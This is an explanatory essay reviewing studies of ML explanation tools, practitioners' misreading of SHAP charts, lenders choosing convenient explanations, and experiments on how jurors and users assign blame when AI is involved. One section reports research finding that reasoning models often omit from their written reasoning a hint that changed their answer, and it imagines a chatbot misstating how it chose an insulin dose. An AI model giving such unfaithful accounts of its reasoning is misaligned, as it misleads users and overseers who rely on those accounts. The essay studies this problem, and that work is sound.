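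### Data scientists who misread the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that many data scientists do not know what a SHAP value is, though they should. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 in American census data from 1994. Five worked with SHAP charts, and the other six with charts from a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input.

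The researchers had planted errors in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do to fill gaps. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. Four of the 11 participants found the jump suspicious or confusing. Another said "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it" and decided that the jump made sense. Only one participant noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

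Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were about as willing as the others to release it. Across the whole survey, only 18% rated the model unready for release, and 14% were neutral. About 6% could accurately describe what the scores on a chart of a single prediction meant. One participant approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit assets.

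People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than people who used SHAP read theirs. This supports the advice from Rudin and from Lima and colleagues to choose interpretable models, although using an interpretable model does not make people suspicious of bad data.

A later experiment included a group without explanation tools. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model.

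| Tool | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 minutes | 59% |
| Additive-model charts | 3.9 minutes | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42% |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 41% |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 4.6 minutes | 42% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The people with tools scored only slightly higher. Those without tools more often read the documentation and wrote their own code. Kaur and colleagues think people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, which a chart lets them find quickly.

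The test was hard for chart readers because each question included a wrong answer that people might choose after a hasty look at the chart. The experiment is therefore better evidence that charts lead people to make certain mistakes than that data scientists would do better work without charts.

Still, a dated record that the product manager opened the SHAP results is limited evidence of what they knew. They may have looked at the nine-year-old's debts for ten seconds and invented a reason for them. A written comment such as "these payments predate the applicant's tenth birthday" would be much better evidence.

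### Explanations used to win approval

Practitioners also use explanations to persuade their colleagues. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people at 20 companies. One interviewee, who had spent nearly a decade building models of customers, gave plots to internal auditors, lawyers and compliance staff so that they could "carry that up the chain". As they came to trust his work, his team gained more freedom over which models to use and needed less monitoring.

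Using a chart this way is worrying if the auditors cannot read it. The explanation was meant to help them check, but it may have led them to check less. However, the auditors may also have had good reasons to trust him, since he had worked with them for a long time.

A few of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed implied that including an explanation could reassure others, as a sign of "due diligence", even when it did not explain any particular decision. Others, in heavily regulated industries, worked with auditors at the start of a project to write a paper setting out what each input means and why using it is lawful. In the loan case, an auditor at that stage could have asked how the bureau matched payments to people and refused to accept the data. An auditor who gets a SHAP chart at the end of the project has much less influence, because the company has already paid for the model.

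Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners, most of them at German companies, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024). One said that companies were still far from removing humans from decisions, so "the business leader has to approve the decision". This comes close to handing the decision to the business side, but the interviewee did not suggest that doing so freed the data scientist of responsibility. Another practitioner used explanations and performance figures to convince colleagues and clients that a model was effective.

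Ten of the 14 found it hard to explain models to people without technical knowledge. Business leaders may therefore be approving models that nobody has managed to explain to them. A leader who approves a model takes on responsibility because of their role, and may become the risk owner under company rules. But the data scientist remains responsible for what they told the leader. If they ran LIME five times, got five different answers and showed the leader only the most reassuring one, the leader's approval makes their conduct worse, because the leader relied on that answer.

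Charts can also make a choice look like the result of a calculation. For *Trust in Data Science* (2018), Passi and Jackson spent six months studying a data science team at a large American e-commerce company, where people with different expertise negotiated over whether to trust a model. They quote the historian Theodore Porter, who called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Porter was writing about numbers in general, but his description would fit a product manager who wants to release a model and presents the SHAP chart as if it had settled the matter.

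Developers sometimes lose interest in giving explanations to users. In *Situated Accountability*, Henriksen, Enni and Bechmann (2021) followed a Scandinavian company of about 30 people as it built AI for hospitals. At first, the developers wanted to show doctors why the model had predicted an illness. After watching clinics at work, they worried that the extra reading would use up the time the AI was meant to save, so they turned to software that would automatically start the tests for a likely illness without displaying a diagnosis. This may well save time, but it gives doctors fewer chances to disagree, and so less of the control that would make it fair to blame them.

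Henriksen and colleagues use Bovens's definition of accountability to identify another weakness. An explanation goes to one doctor, who has to judge it alone, and if she finds it unconvincing, the developer faces no consequences. She needs to be able to send her objection to someone with the power to make the developer respond.

### When two methods disagree

Practitioners have reasons to distrust the explanations. Hong and colleagues interviewed one who called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed. He found SHAP more consistent but wasn't sure that this was good enough. Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues interviewed 42 practitioners for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023). One had seen SHAP-style values indicate that an input raised a prediction when it should have lowered it. Only one of the 42 reported using explanation techniques in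 a working product to increase trust.

Two methods can also rank the same inputs differently without either making a mistake, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Suppose the loan model uses the number of late payments, the total days overdue and income, and the two payment inputs carry the same information. The model predicts a 10% chance of default when it knows none of the inputs, 28% when it knows one or both payment inputs but not income, 16% when it knows only income, and 34% when it knows all three.

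The Shapley method averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could become known. Of the two payment inputs, whichever comes first adds 18 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 9. Income always adds 6, so it gets 6. A simpler method, often called leave-one-out, starts with every input known, hides one and measures how far the prediction falls.

| Input | Shapley contribution | Fall when hidden |
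|---|---|---|
| Number of late payments | 9 points | 0 points |
| Total days overdue | 9 points | 0 points |
| Income | 6 points | 6 points |

The Shapley method ranks income last, while leave-one-out ranks it first. If the lender hides the number of late payments, the model can still use the days overdue, and the prediction stays at 34%. Both columns are correct because the methods measure different things. But as with counterfactuals, the lender's choice of method affects whether the applicant checks her payment history or tries to earn more.

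The chief engineer at the Scandinavian company described a similar difficulty. If pulse and blood pressure always rise together, a model may ignore one of them. The explanation will then give that one no weight, even though both matter medically, and a doctor could misunderstand the patient's condition.

In a study mentioned by Habiba and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about conflicts between explanation methods and measured how often common methods disagree. They found that the methods often disagree, and that practitioners tend to settle the matter by rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method. This may be harmless when someone is looking for bugs, because they can investigate everything that either method highlights, but it is a poor way to decide who was at fault.

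### Explainers with opposed interests

The disagreement problem is more serious when the person who chooses the method benefits from a particular answer, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They call a context adversarial when the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests, for example when an applicant wants to challenge a lender's refusal.

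Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no single correct post-hoc explanation to check a lender's explanation against. The lender chooses the method, its settings and the comparison group, and can keep trying until it finds an explanation that suits it. The applicant sees only the result. A regulator with access to the model could test the lender's explanation, but could also test the model directly and would hardly need the explanation. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging their own model, where the explainer has no reason to choose a flattering explanation.

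In the loan example, a lender that did not want to discuss its payment data could choose leave-one-out and, without lying, tell the applicant that income mattered most. Henriksen and colleagues note that people can also deliberately build misleading explanations.

To stop lenders from picking a convenient method for each applicant, a regulator could prescribe the method and the comparison group, though the prescribed method would not necessarily suit every model. An independent body could also choose which inputs to change and require the lender to rerun the model. This kind of test worked in the insulin case, and it would depend much less on the lender's preferences.

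The lender and the applicant sometimes have the same interests. People in finance told Hong and colleagues that bank representatives wanted to know why the model had refused a loan, sometimes more than the customer did, because they hoped to turn the refusal into an approval. Such a representative would be glad to learn that the late payments belonged to somebody else. The two sides' interests conflict more when the applicant asks for compensation, or asks how many other people the lender has refused for the same reason.

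Companies may also limit what they disclose. In *Who needs to know what, when?*, Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 employees of a large technology and consulting company about explaining AI, and the concerns they raised included a fear of revealing too much. This fear can be legitimate, since a detailed explanation may expose trade secrets. But an applicant who receives the explanation cannot tell whether the company left something out to protect a secret or to avoid blame.

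### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text in much the same way as they generate the answer, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer, even though it looks like a better explanation than a bar chart.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

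Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a man with diabetes to inject 11 units of insulin and writes that it calculated the dose from his dinner, when it actually copied the figure from an example in the hospital's instructions. An investigator who trusted the written reasoning would ask the man what he had eaten, and might never ask who wrote the instructions. The investigator could test whether the example affected the dose by removing it and running the chatbot again, several times if its answers vary.

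Written reasoning is more useful when it reveals a problem. If an engineer reads before the release that the chatbot is ignoring a fault warning from the glucose sensor, the engineer has good reason to investigate. The engineer learns much less from reasoning that looks fine, because the model may have left out something important.

### What finding a bug is worth

Even an unreliable explanation can lead someone to a real bug. LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the program that sorted online posts, and the Scandinavian developers found explanations valuable for debugging, though they gave up on showing them to doctors. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, a participant with only two months' experience of machine learning worried about the jump in predicted income for people in their late thirties.

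An explanation can be inaccurate and still help a developer find errors in the data, because the developer can check the data directly. If a SHAP chart exaggerates the effect of late payments but leads the data scientist to a record of a nine-year-old with a credit history, the chart's error hardly matters, since anyone can see the impossible dates in the file. Responsibility then depends on who learned of the dates and what they did about them, not on whether the SHAP chart was accurate.

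A review that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In Kaur and colleagues' first study, 7 of the 11 data scientists missed the false ages. If that rate held elsewhere and reviewers worked independently, all three members of a review team would miss such an error with probability

$$\left(\frac{7}{11}\right)^3\approx 0.26$$

The figure would be 75% for the federal employees listed under three names, an error that 10 of the 11 participants missed. Eleven people are too few for a precise estimate, but the real rates could easily be worse, because the researchers asked specifically about age and type of employer, while an ordinary reviewer has to decide where to look. Colleagues also tend to make the same mistakes, which would make it more likely that all of them miss an error.

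A software company that says "we examined the model with SHAP and found no problems" has not shown that it took reasonable care. It could make the claim more convincing by first testing its reviewers as Kaur and colleagues did. It could plant errors in a copy of the data, such as late payments dated before the borrower was born, and record how many the reviewers found. If they found nine out of ten, a clean report on the real model would be some evidence that it was sound, but if they found only two, the product manager would know that the report was no reason to release the model.

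## Experiments on whom observers and jurors blame

Newspaper readers and jurors usually see an explanation only after someone has been harmed, and they have to decide who should have prevented it. Staff who review a model, by contrast, are looking for faults they can still fix. Lima and Grgić-Hlača warned in 2022 that explanations might lead readers and jurors to blame the software, and they published a test of part of that warning in 2023.

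### One-sentence explanations

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three experiments with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a recent graduate who applied for a job and was rejected by the company's AI. Some participants saw a rejection email that gave no reason. Others saw an email explaining that the AI rejected her because she lacked the necessary experience, or one explaining that it rejected her because she was a woman.

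Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and Systemy each deserved, from 0 ("no blame at all") to 6 ("extreme blame"). Systemy, which the paper calls the AI's user, is a deployer, like the lender in the loan case.

The other two experiments described a fictional hospital. A patient named Taylor came to the emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, which are common signs of a heart attack. The hospital's AI classified her as non-critical, and she had to wait. Some participants read no explanation for the decision. Others read that it was because she had no existing medical conditions, or because she was a woman. In the third experiment, some versions described Taylor as African American, and some gave her symptoms of kidney failure. Lima and colleagues added these versions because doctors may lawfully consider race in some decisions about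 kidney disease, whereas no employer would admit to rejecting a woman because of her sex.

| Experiment | Reason the AI gave | Blame of the AI | Blame of the developer | Blame of the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (209 people) | None | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| | Lack of experience | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| | Gender | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |
| Hospital (406 people) | None | 3.62 | 4.27 | 4.74 |
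| | No existing conditions | 3.04 | 3.96 | 4.54 |
| | Gender | 3.71 | 4.96 | 5.06 |
| Hospital, more versions (538 people) | None | 3.05 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
| | No existing conditions | 3.19 | 4.02 | 4.69 |
| | Gender or race | 3.17 | 4.88 | 4.93 |

The ordinary explanations made little difference. Averaged across the three experiments, weighted by number of participants, blame of the developer was 0.01 points higher with an ordinary explanation than with none, and blame of the deployer was 0.05 points lower. Blame of the AI was 0.24 points lower, the opposite of what Lima and Grgić-Hlača had feared. However, when Lima and colleagues combined the experiments, they found no reliable effect on blame of the developer, the deployer or the AI. Participants had noticed the explanations, because they rated the AI 1.5 to 2.1 points higher for having explained its decision.

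The discriminatory explanations had a clear effect on blame of the developer, which rose by 1.74, 0.70 and 1.00 points compared with no explanation. Lima and colleagues measured the size of such effects with a statistic called partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

$SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in ratings between groups that saw different explanations, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that the experiment's conditions leave unexplained. For the developer, the result was 0.17 in the hiring experiment and 0.06 and 0.07 in the hospital experiments. For the AI, it was at most 0.02.

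The evidence about deployers is more mixed. Systemy received 1.16 points more blame when its AI rejected Taylor for being a woman, but the hospital received only about 0.3 points more than when the AI gave no reason, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants already gave the hospital about 4.7 out of 6 points of blame when the AI gave no reason, so there was less room for blame to rise.

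Blame therefore depended on what the explanation revealed. Suppose Systemy's AI had rejected Taylor because of her gender, but the company told her that she lacked experience. Going by the averages in the table, the AI's developer would receive 3.78 points of blame instead of 5.25. A company that chooses its own explanations can avoid this extra blame by leaving out the incriminating reason, without having to persuade anyone that the software is at fault.

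Real explanations also seldom reveal discrimination this explicitly. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that most hiring software that discriminates against women does so indirectly, without using gender as an input. If a SHAP chart highlighted a gap in employment, as it might in the Workday case, readers would have to work out that women are more likely to have such gaps, and many would not make that connection. The experiments are good evidence that people react to an explicit statement of discrimination, but much weaker evidence that they would react to a chart from which an expert could infer it.

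Participants did not rate how much blame Taylor herself deserved, so the experiments did not test the other half of the 2022 warning, that explanations make the affected person seem to have been in control. A better test would tell Taylor that she would have got the job with two more years of experience, and ask participants whether she should have known that before applying. The questions also treated the developer as a single party, so a participant could picture a large company or one programmer. They did not ask about data scientists or product managers separately, so the results don't show how observers would divide blame between them.

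### Bad luck and learning machines

In the hospital experiments, half the participants read that a doctor saw Taylor after eight hours and prescribed medication. The others read that she died before receiving proper care. Those who read that she died blamed the hospital about 0.8 points more, the developer nearly 0.5 points more, and the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 points more.

The AI made the same decision in both versions, and the hospital left the patient waiting just as long. The version in which she died contained no more carelessness than the other, though a death arguably gives people more reason to look for it. The outcome had more effect than the AI's explanation on how much people blamed the hospital. This is a problem for any company hoping a good explanation will protect its reputation after a disaster.

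Lima and colleagues also tried to test a version of Matthias's argument that learning machines escape their makers' control. They told some participants that the hospital's AI had learned from past decisions, without explicit rules from its developers. This barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had, and it had no significant effect on blame. Most of these participants apparently didn't see a responsibility gap in a system that nobody programmed line by line. However, the description was only two sentences long, and a lawyer with an expert witness might be better at persuading them that the developer lacked control.

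### An explanation that clears a colleague

An earlier experiment, Kim and Hinds's *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), had a different result. It varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

Lima and colleagues describe the people who received less blame as the robot's users. These users were closer to co-workers than to Systemy or the hospital, which may be why the two results differ. Kim and Hinds based their experiment on observations of a delivery robot in a hospital. Hsiung, León and colleagues (2023), in *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*, mention nurses who worked with such a robot and, when it did something inexplicable, blamed their co-workers for disturbing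 it. An explanation such as "I stopped because the lift is out of order" would have immediately shown that the co-workers were not at fault.

The explanations in Taylor's case could not clear anyone of blame in this way. No participant suspected that a clerk at Systemy had typed in the wrong qualifications, and participants could not learn from "you do not have the necessary experience" whether the developer had tested the software. If this is right, an explanation changes whom people blame when it changes their beliefs about who caused the problem, and otherwise has little effect. Both results would then be correct, though the experiments are seventeen years apart and differ in many other ways.

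Hsiung and colleagues offer some support for this account. They had 55 people carry a weighted box along a fixed path with a human partner, and some pairs met a surprising event on the way. People who had no surprise tended to blame themselves, although the researchers had expected people to blame their partners when the task went badly. Those who had a surprise showed no clear difference between blaming themselves, their partner and the event. People may therefore judge a person less harshly when they can see another possible cause. But the experiment was small, involved no robot, and tested a surprise rather than an explanation.

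In the loan case, this effect could help the loan officer. Her manager might assume she mistyped the applicant's details, until an explanation showed that the refusal came from three late payments in the bureau's file. The manager might then blame her less for the mistake and start to ask why she had not checked the payments.

### Whether blaming the machine spares people

The 2022 warning was based on the assumptions that an explanation makes software seem to act for reasons and that people blame it more as a result. There is some evidence for the second assumption. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) is one of several studies of whether people treat AI as having a guilty mind (*mens rea* in law). Its 347 participants judged an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new type of fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more blame participants moved from its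 human user to the AI.

Giving a machine more independence has a similar effect. Kim and Hinds found that when a robot was more autonomous, people blamed it more and blamed themselves and other participants less. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared identical harms caused by human drivers and self-driving cars, and by human and robot soldiers. People blamed a driver more than someone using a self-driving car. As the humans became less involved in the harm, or knew less about the programming that led to it, participants shifted blame to others.

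By Matthias's test, it seems reasonable to blame someone asleep in the back of a self-driving car less than a driver, because the passenger has less control. This shift would be worrying only if the blame went to the car instead of the company that made it.

Lima and colleagues used participants' comments about their ratings to examine whether blaming the AI took blame away from the developer. Participants whose comments treated the AI as something one can blame gave it about 1.8 points more blame than other participants did, and they also gave the developer 0.3 points more. Lima and colleagues conclude that blaming the AI did not reduce the blame given to the developer.

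That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Some people are harsher than others and blame everybody more, so blame of the AI and blame of the developer would rise together across participants even if each person would have blamed the developer more had there been no AI to blame. Experiments that varied the machine's sophistication or autonomy are better evidence, and in them some blame did shift. But they mostly concern the person using the machine, and a developer can't assume that it would benefit in the same way.

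The experimental conditions alone accounted for 3% of the variation in blame of the AI, and adding participants' comments raised this to 44%. Lima and colleagues take this as evidence that people first decide whether a machine is the kind of thing one can blame. But participants wrote the comments to justify their own ratings, and someone who has just given the AI 6 points is unlikely to add that "blame cannot be assigned to software". The comments therefore explain less of the blame than the 44% suggests.

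*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people thought even basic AI assistants shared responsibility with their human users, despite seeing the assistants very much as tools. More active assistants received more credit than blame.

Studies conflict on whether people blame a machine more when harm occurs. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed a robot less than a human or a group of humans for the same harm, and blamed it less when harm occurred than when it did not. In the hospital experiments, people blamed the AI more when Taylor died. The hospital result is more convincing because it appeared in two separate samples, while the opposite result for the robot was barely statistically significant in one version of the scenario and not significant in the other.

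One-sentence explanations may be too short to make software seem to have a mind. *Blaming Humans and Machines* appeared in April 2023, when few people had talked much to a chatbot. A system that apologises, defends its decision and answers follow-up questions might attract more blame than one that only adds a line to a rejection email.

### Ratings and percentages

Participants in the three experiments could give the AI, the developer and the deployer 6 points each, but a jury that has to divide responsibility, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and the driver, can assign more to one party only by assigning less to another.

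The difference matters for the discriminatory explanation. With no explanation, the developer in the hiring experiment received 3.51 points and Systemy 3.91. If jurors turned these into shares of the blame and left out the AI, which cannot pay, the developer's share would be

$$\frac{3.51}{3.51+3.91}\approx 47\%$$

After the discriminatory explanation, the ratings were 5.25 and 5.07, so the share would be 51%. People were much angrier with both companies, but the division between them would hardly change. The anger might still lead a jury to find the companies liable or to award large punitive damages.

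This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether jurors would convert their feelings into percentages this way. But it shows why an experiment with separate scales may miss a shift that matters in court, or suggest one that would disappear if people had to divide a fixed total.

### Radiologists and mock jurors

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked a question closer to the one a court would ask. They gave members of the public a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The abnormality was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in the version 652 people judged, and a cancer in the version 682 others judged. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

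Each participant decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient or the patient's family.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
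| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants placed clearly more blame on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had found than on one who had no AI. If the AI had missed the bleed too, they blamed the radiologist slightly less than one who had no AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologist a lot in the brain-bleed case. The experiment used two error rates, the false omission rate, which is the share of scans the AI clears that contain an abnormality, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of its alarms that are false. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 scans, clears 900 and flags 100. If 9 of the cleared scans contain a bleed, its false omission rate is 1%. If 50 of the flagged scans are normal, its false discovery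 rate is 50%.

Both figures could reasonably affect a juror. If an AI is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, which makes the radiologist's mistake more forgivable. If half of its alarms are false, the radiologist has a reason to doubt any one of them. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic to doctors when they learn otherwise.

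However, jurors may have been too lenient about the false alarms. If half of the alarms are false, each alarm still means a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed, which is an excellent reason for a careful second look. Learned Hand's test weighs the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and severity of the harm, and here a few minutes of checking could prevent a serious brain injury. The radiologist's own examination would lower the chance of a bleed, but a patient's lawyer would surely still make this argument, and these participants never heard from a lawyer.

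Disclosure also had a much smaller effect in the cancer case, at 7 percentage points for one error rate and less than 6 for the other. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have judged the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

None of this tests the kind of explanation that SHAP or LIME produces. Participants learned the AI's error rate, which describes its general performance, but not why it flagged this particular scan. The result might be quite different if they saw the scan with the bleed circled in red. A radiologist who had ignored that image would look worse than one who had ignored a bare warning. But the image might help the defence if the AI had circled a harmless shadow on the other side of the brain and been right about the bleed only by luck.

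### Reading the scan before the AI's answer

The same researchers then tested whether the order of the radiologist's work mattered. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 people, who read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

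Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. The other 140 were told that the radiologist read the scan without the AI, then again with its result, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of these, 74 (52.9%) sided with the patient. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the 52.9% figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who used no AI.

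Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* states that the researchers did not explore the reasons for the difference. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice, or they may have been reassured that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion before seeing the AI's answer. An experiment in which the radiologist looked twice, but only after seeing the AI's result, could distinguish between these explanations. A hospital would want to know which is right because a second look takes time, whereas asking radiologists to write down an opinion before they see the AI's answer might take very little extra time.

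A lender could use a similar procedure by having the loan officer record her own view of an application before she saw the model's score. If she had written "decline", the lender could show that she had not simply obeyed the model. But if she had written "approve" and changed her mind when she saw 34%, the record would show how much the model had influenced her. The radiologist in the experiment never changed his or her mind, so the results don't show how jurors would judge someone who did.

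### From single jurors to a jury

Participants in these experiments answered alone, in an online survey, while jurors discuss a case and try to agree. Discussion could make the difference between the two radiologists larger. Suppose twelve jurors each side with the patient with probability $p$, independently of one another. The chance that at least seven do so before they start to talk is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{12}\binom{12}{k}p^k(1-p)^{12-k}$$

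The chance that a majority of jurors initially side against the radiologist is about 94% if the radiologist read the scan once ($p=0.747$) and about 47% if the radiologist read it twice ($p=0.529$). If the minority usually gives way, the radiologist who read the scan once would almost always lose, and the other would have a reasonable chance of winning. But one persuasive juror could change everybody's mind, especially after the jury has heard days of expert evidence instead of reading a few paragraphs. The results are even weaker evidence about countries where judges decide malpractice cases without a jury.

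The radiologist was also the only defendant. Participants who thought the hospital had bought a poor product, or that the product's developer had tolerated too many false alarms, could express this only by siding with the radiologist. Some of the leniency after the researchers disclosed the error rates may therefore reflect blame that participants would have assigned to the developer. The experiment cannot distinguish this from sympathy for a doctor with an unreliable tool.

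Following the AI may look like the safest course for a doctor. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which legal researchers asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow advice to give an unusual treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, since a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". A radiologist who thinks an alarm is false may order another scan anyway, which the patient has to undergo and somebody has to pay for.

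## Studies of whether users of AI advice feel less responsible

Studies of how responsible people feel for a mistake after acting on AI advice have mostly varied how much choice they have or who is officially accountable for the result, and only occasionally the explanation. Jurors' opinions do not show how responsible these people feel. Neither does defensive behavior, since a radiologist who orders another scan for fear of a lawsuit may still feel entirely responsible for the patient.

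### A drone with one option left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. They then had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI could grey some out, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

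In the first nine videos, the AI never ruled out the right action, so participants given only one option had little chance of choosing wrongly. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Give Me a Choice*, a companion paper on the same experiment, that they wanted every participant to experience at least one crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they, the system and its developer were responsible for the crash.

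People with one option felt much less responsible than the others. Those with two, four and six options did not differ reliably from each other. The size of the effect follows from the test that Faas and colleagues used, which ranks all the ratings from lowest to highest and compares the groups' average ranks. Dividing the test's result, $H$, by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups:

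$$\frac{H}{N-1}=\frac{98.87}{273}\approx 0.36$$

That is a large effect for a single change to a screen. The share for the AI's responsibility was only about 0.04. According to the paper's abstract, these ratings did not change, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly, so on this evidence, people who felt less responsible did not hold the company that built the system more responsible.

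Participants with six options could not have prevented the last crash either. They felt responsible because they seemed to have had a choice, which was reasonable to believe after nine rounds in which one action always worked. Nobody had a meaningful choice in the round that Faas and colleagues asked about, yet the researchers conclude that people felt responsible only when they had one. They also warn designers against "pseudo-choices", and their result supports that warning. If an employer left staff with several useless options, the staff would probably still blame themselves.

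The experiment varied how much choice people had, and nobody saw the AI's reasons for greyed-out actions, so the result does not show how a SHAP chart would affect anyone's sense of responsibility. It does suggest that advice can narrow people's options considerably without making them feel less responsible, as long as they still have a decision to make. A loan officer who can only click "decline" would probably feel less responsible for a refusal, while one who sees a chart and can still approve the loan might not. But the chart could also persuade the second officer that refusal is the only sensible decision, and the experiment does not show whether being persuaded feels like having no choice.

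### Feeling more responsible beside an AI

Working with an AI can also make people feel more responsible. In experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), people imagined approving bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system. They then read that an audit had found their team at fault, for example for discriminatory lending. Participants divided the responsibility between themselves and their partner on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the participant was solely responsible.

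| Experiment | Own share with an AI partner | Own share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, 302 people | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Loans that customers could not repay, 296 people | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending again, the part of a 601-person study that judged themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The scale makes these figures hard to interpret. Someone who thinks software cannot be responsible has to move the slider towards themselves, whether or not they feel any worse. Participants also could not assign a share to the bank or the AI's developer. The experiments therefore show that people are reluctant to leave responsibility with a machine, but not necessarily that they feel more responsible themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their four experiments, though the effect appeared in all of them.

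Their explanation fits the drone study, since in both cases people gave more responsibility to whoever seemed to have had a choice. In another of the experiments, 602 people judged somebody else's team and saw the AI as much less free to decide than a human colleague. This accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 points by which the human's share rose. The imagined banker could have overruled the AI, while the drone's overseer with one option could not overrule anything.

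The quality of the advice probably also affects how responsible users feel. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports that participants rated another person's responsibility at 4.0 on average when that person used an accurate system and 5.2 when the system was less accurate. They rated their own responsibility in much the same way. So people may feel least responsible for the mistakes of very good models, which they are also least likely to be looking for.

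### Managers who want someone to blame

Some people take advice partly to share the blame if a decision turns out badly. *Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023) tested this on 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The managers had to forecast sales of walking frames, with a recommendation from either a marketing expert or an AI. The recommendation was the same in both cases and deliberately poor. Managers whose forecasts missed by more than 10% had to write a justification to the board, but in half of the conditions those who left the recommendation unchanged were exempt, which made the adviser "blamable".

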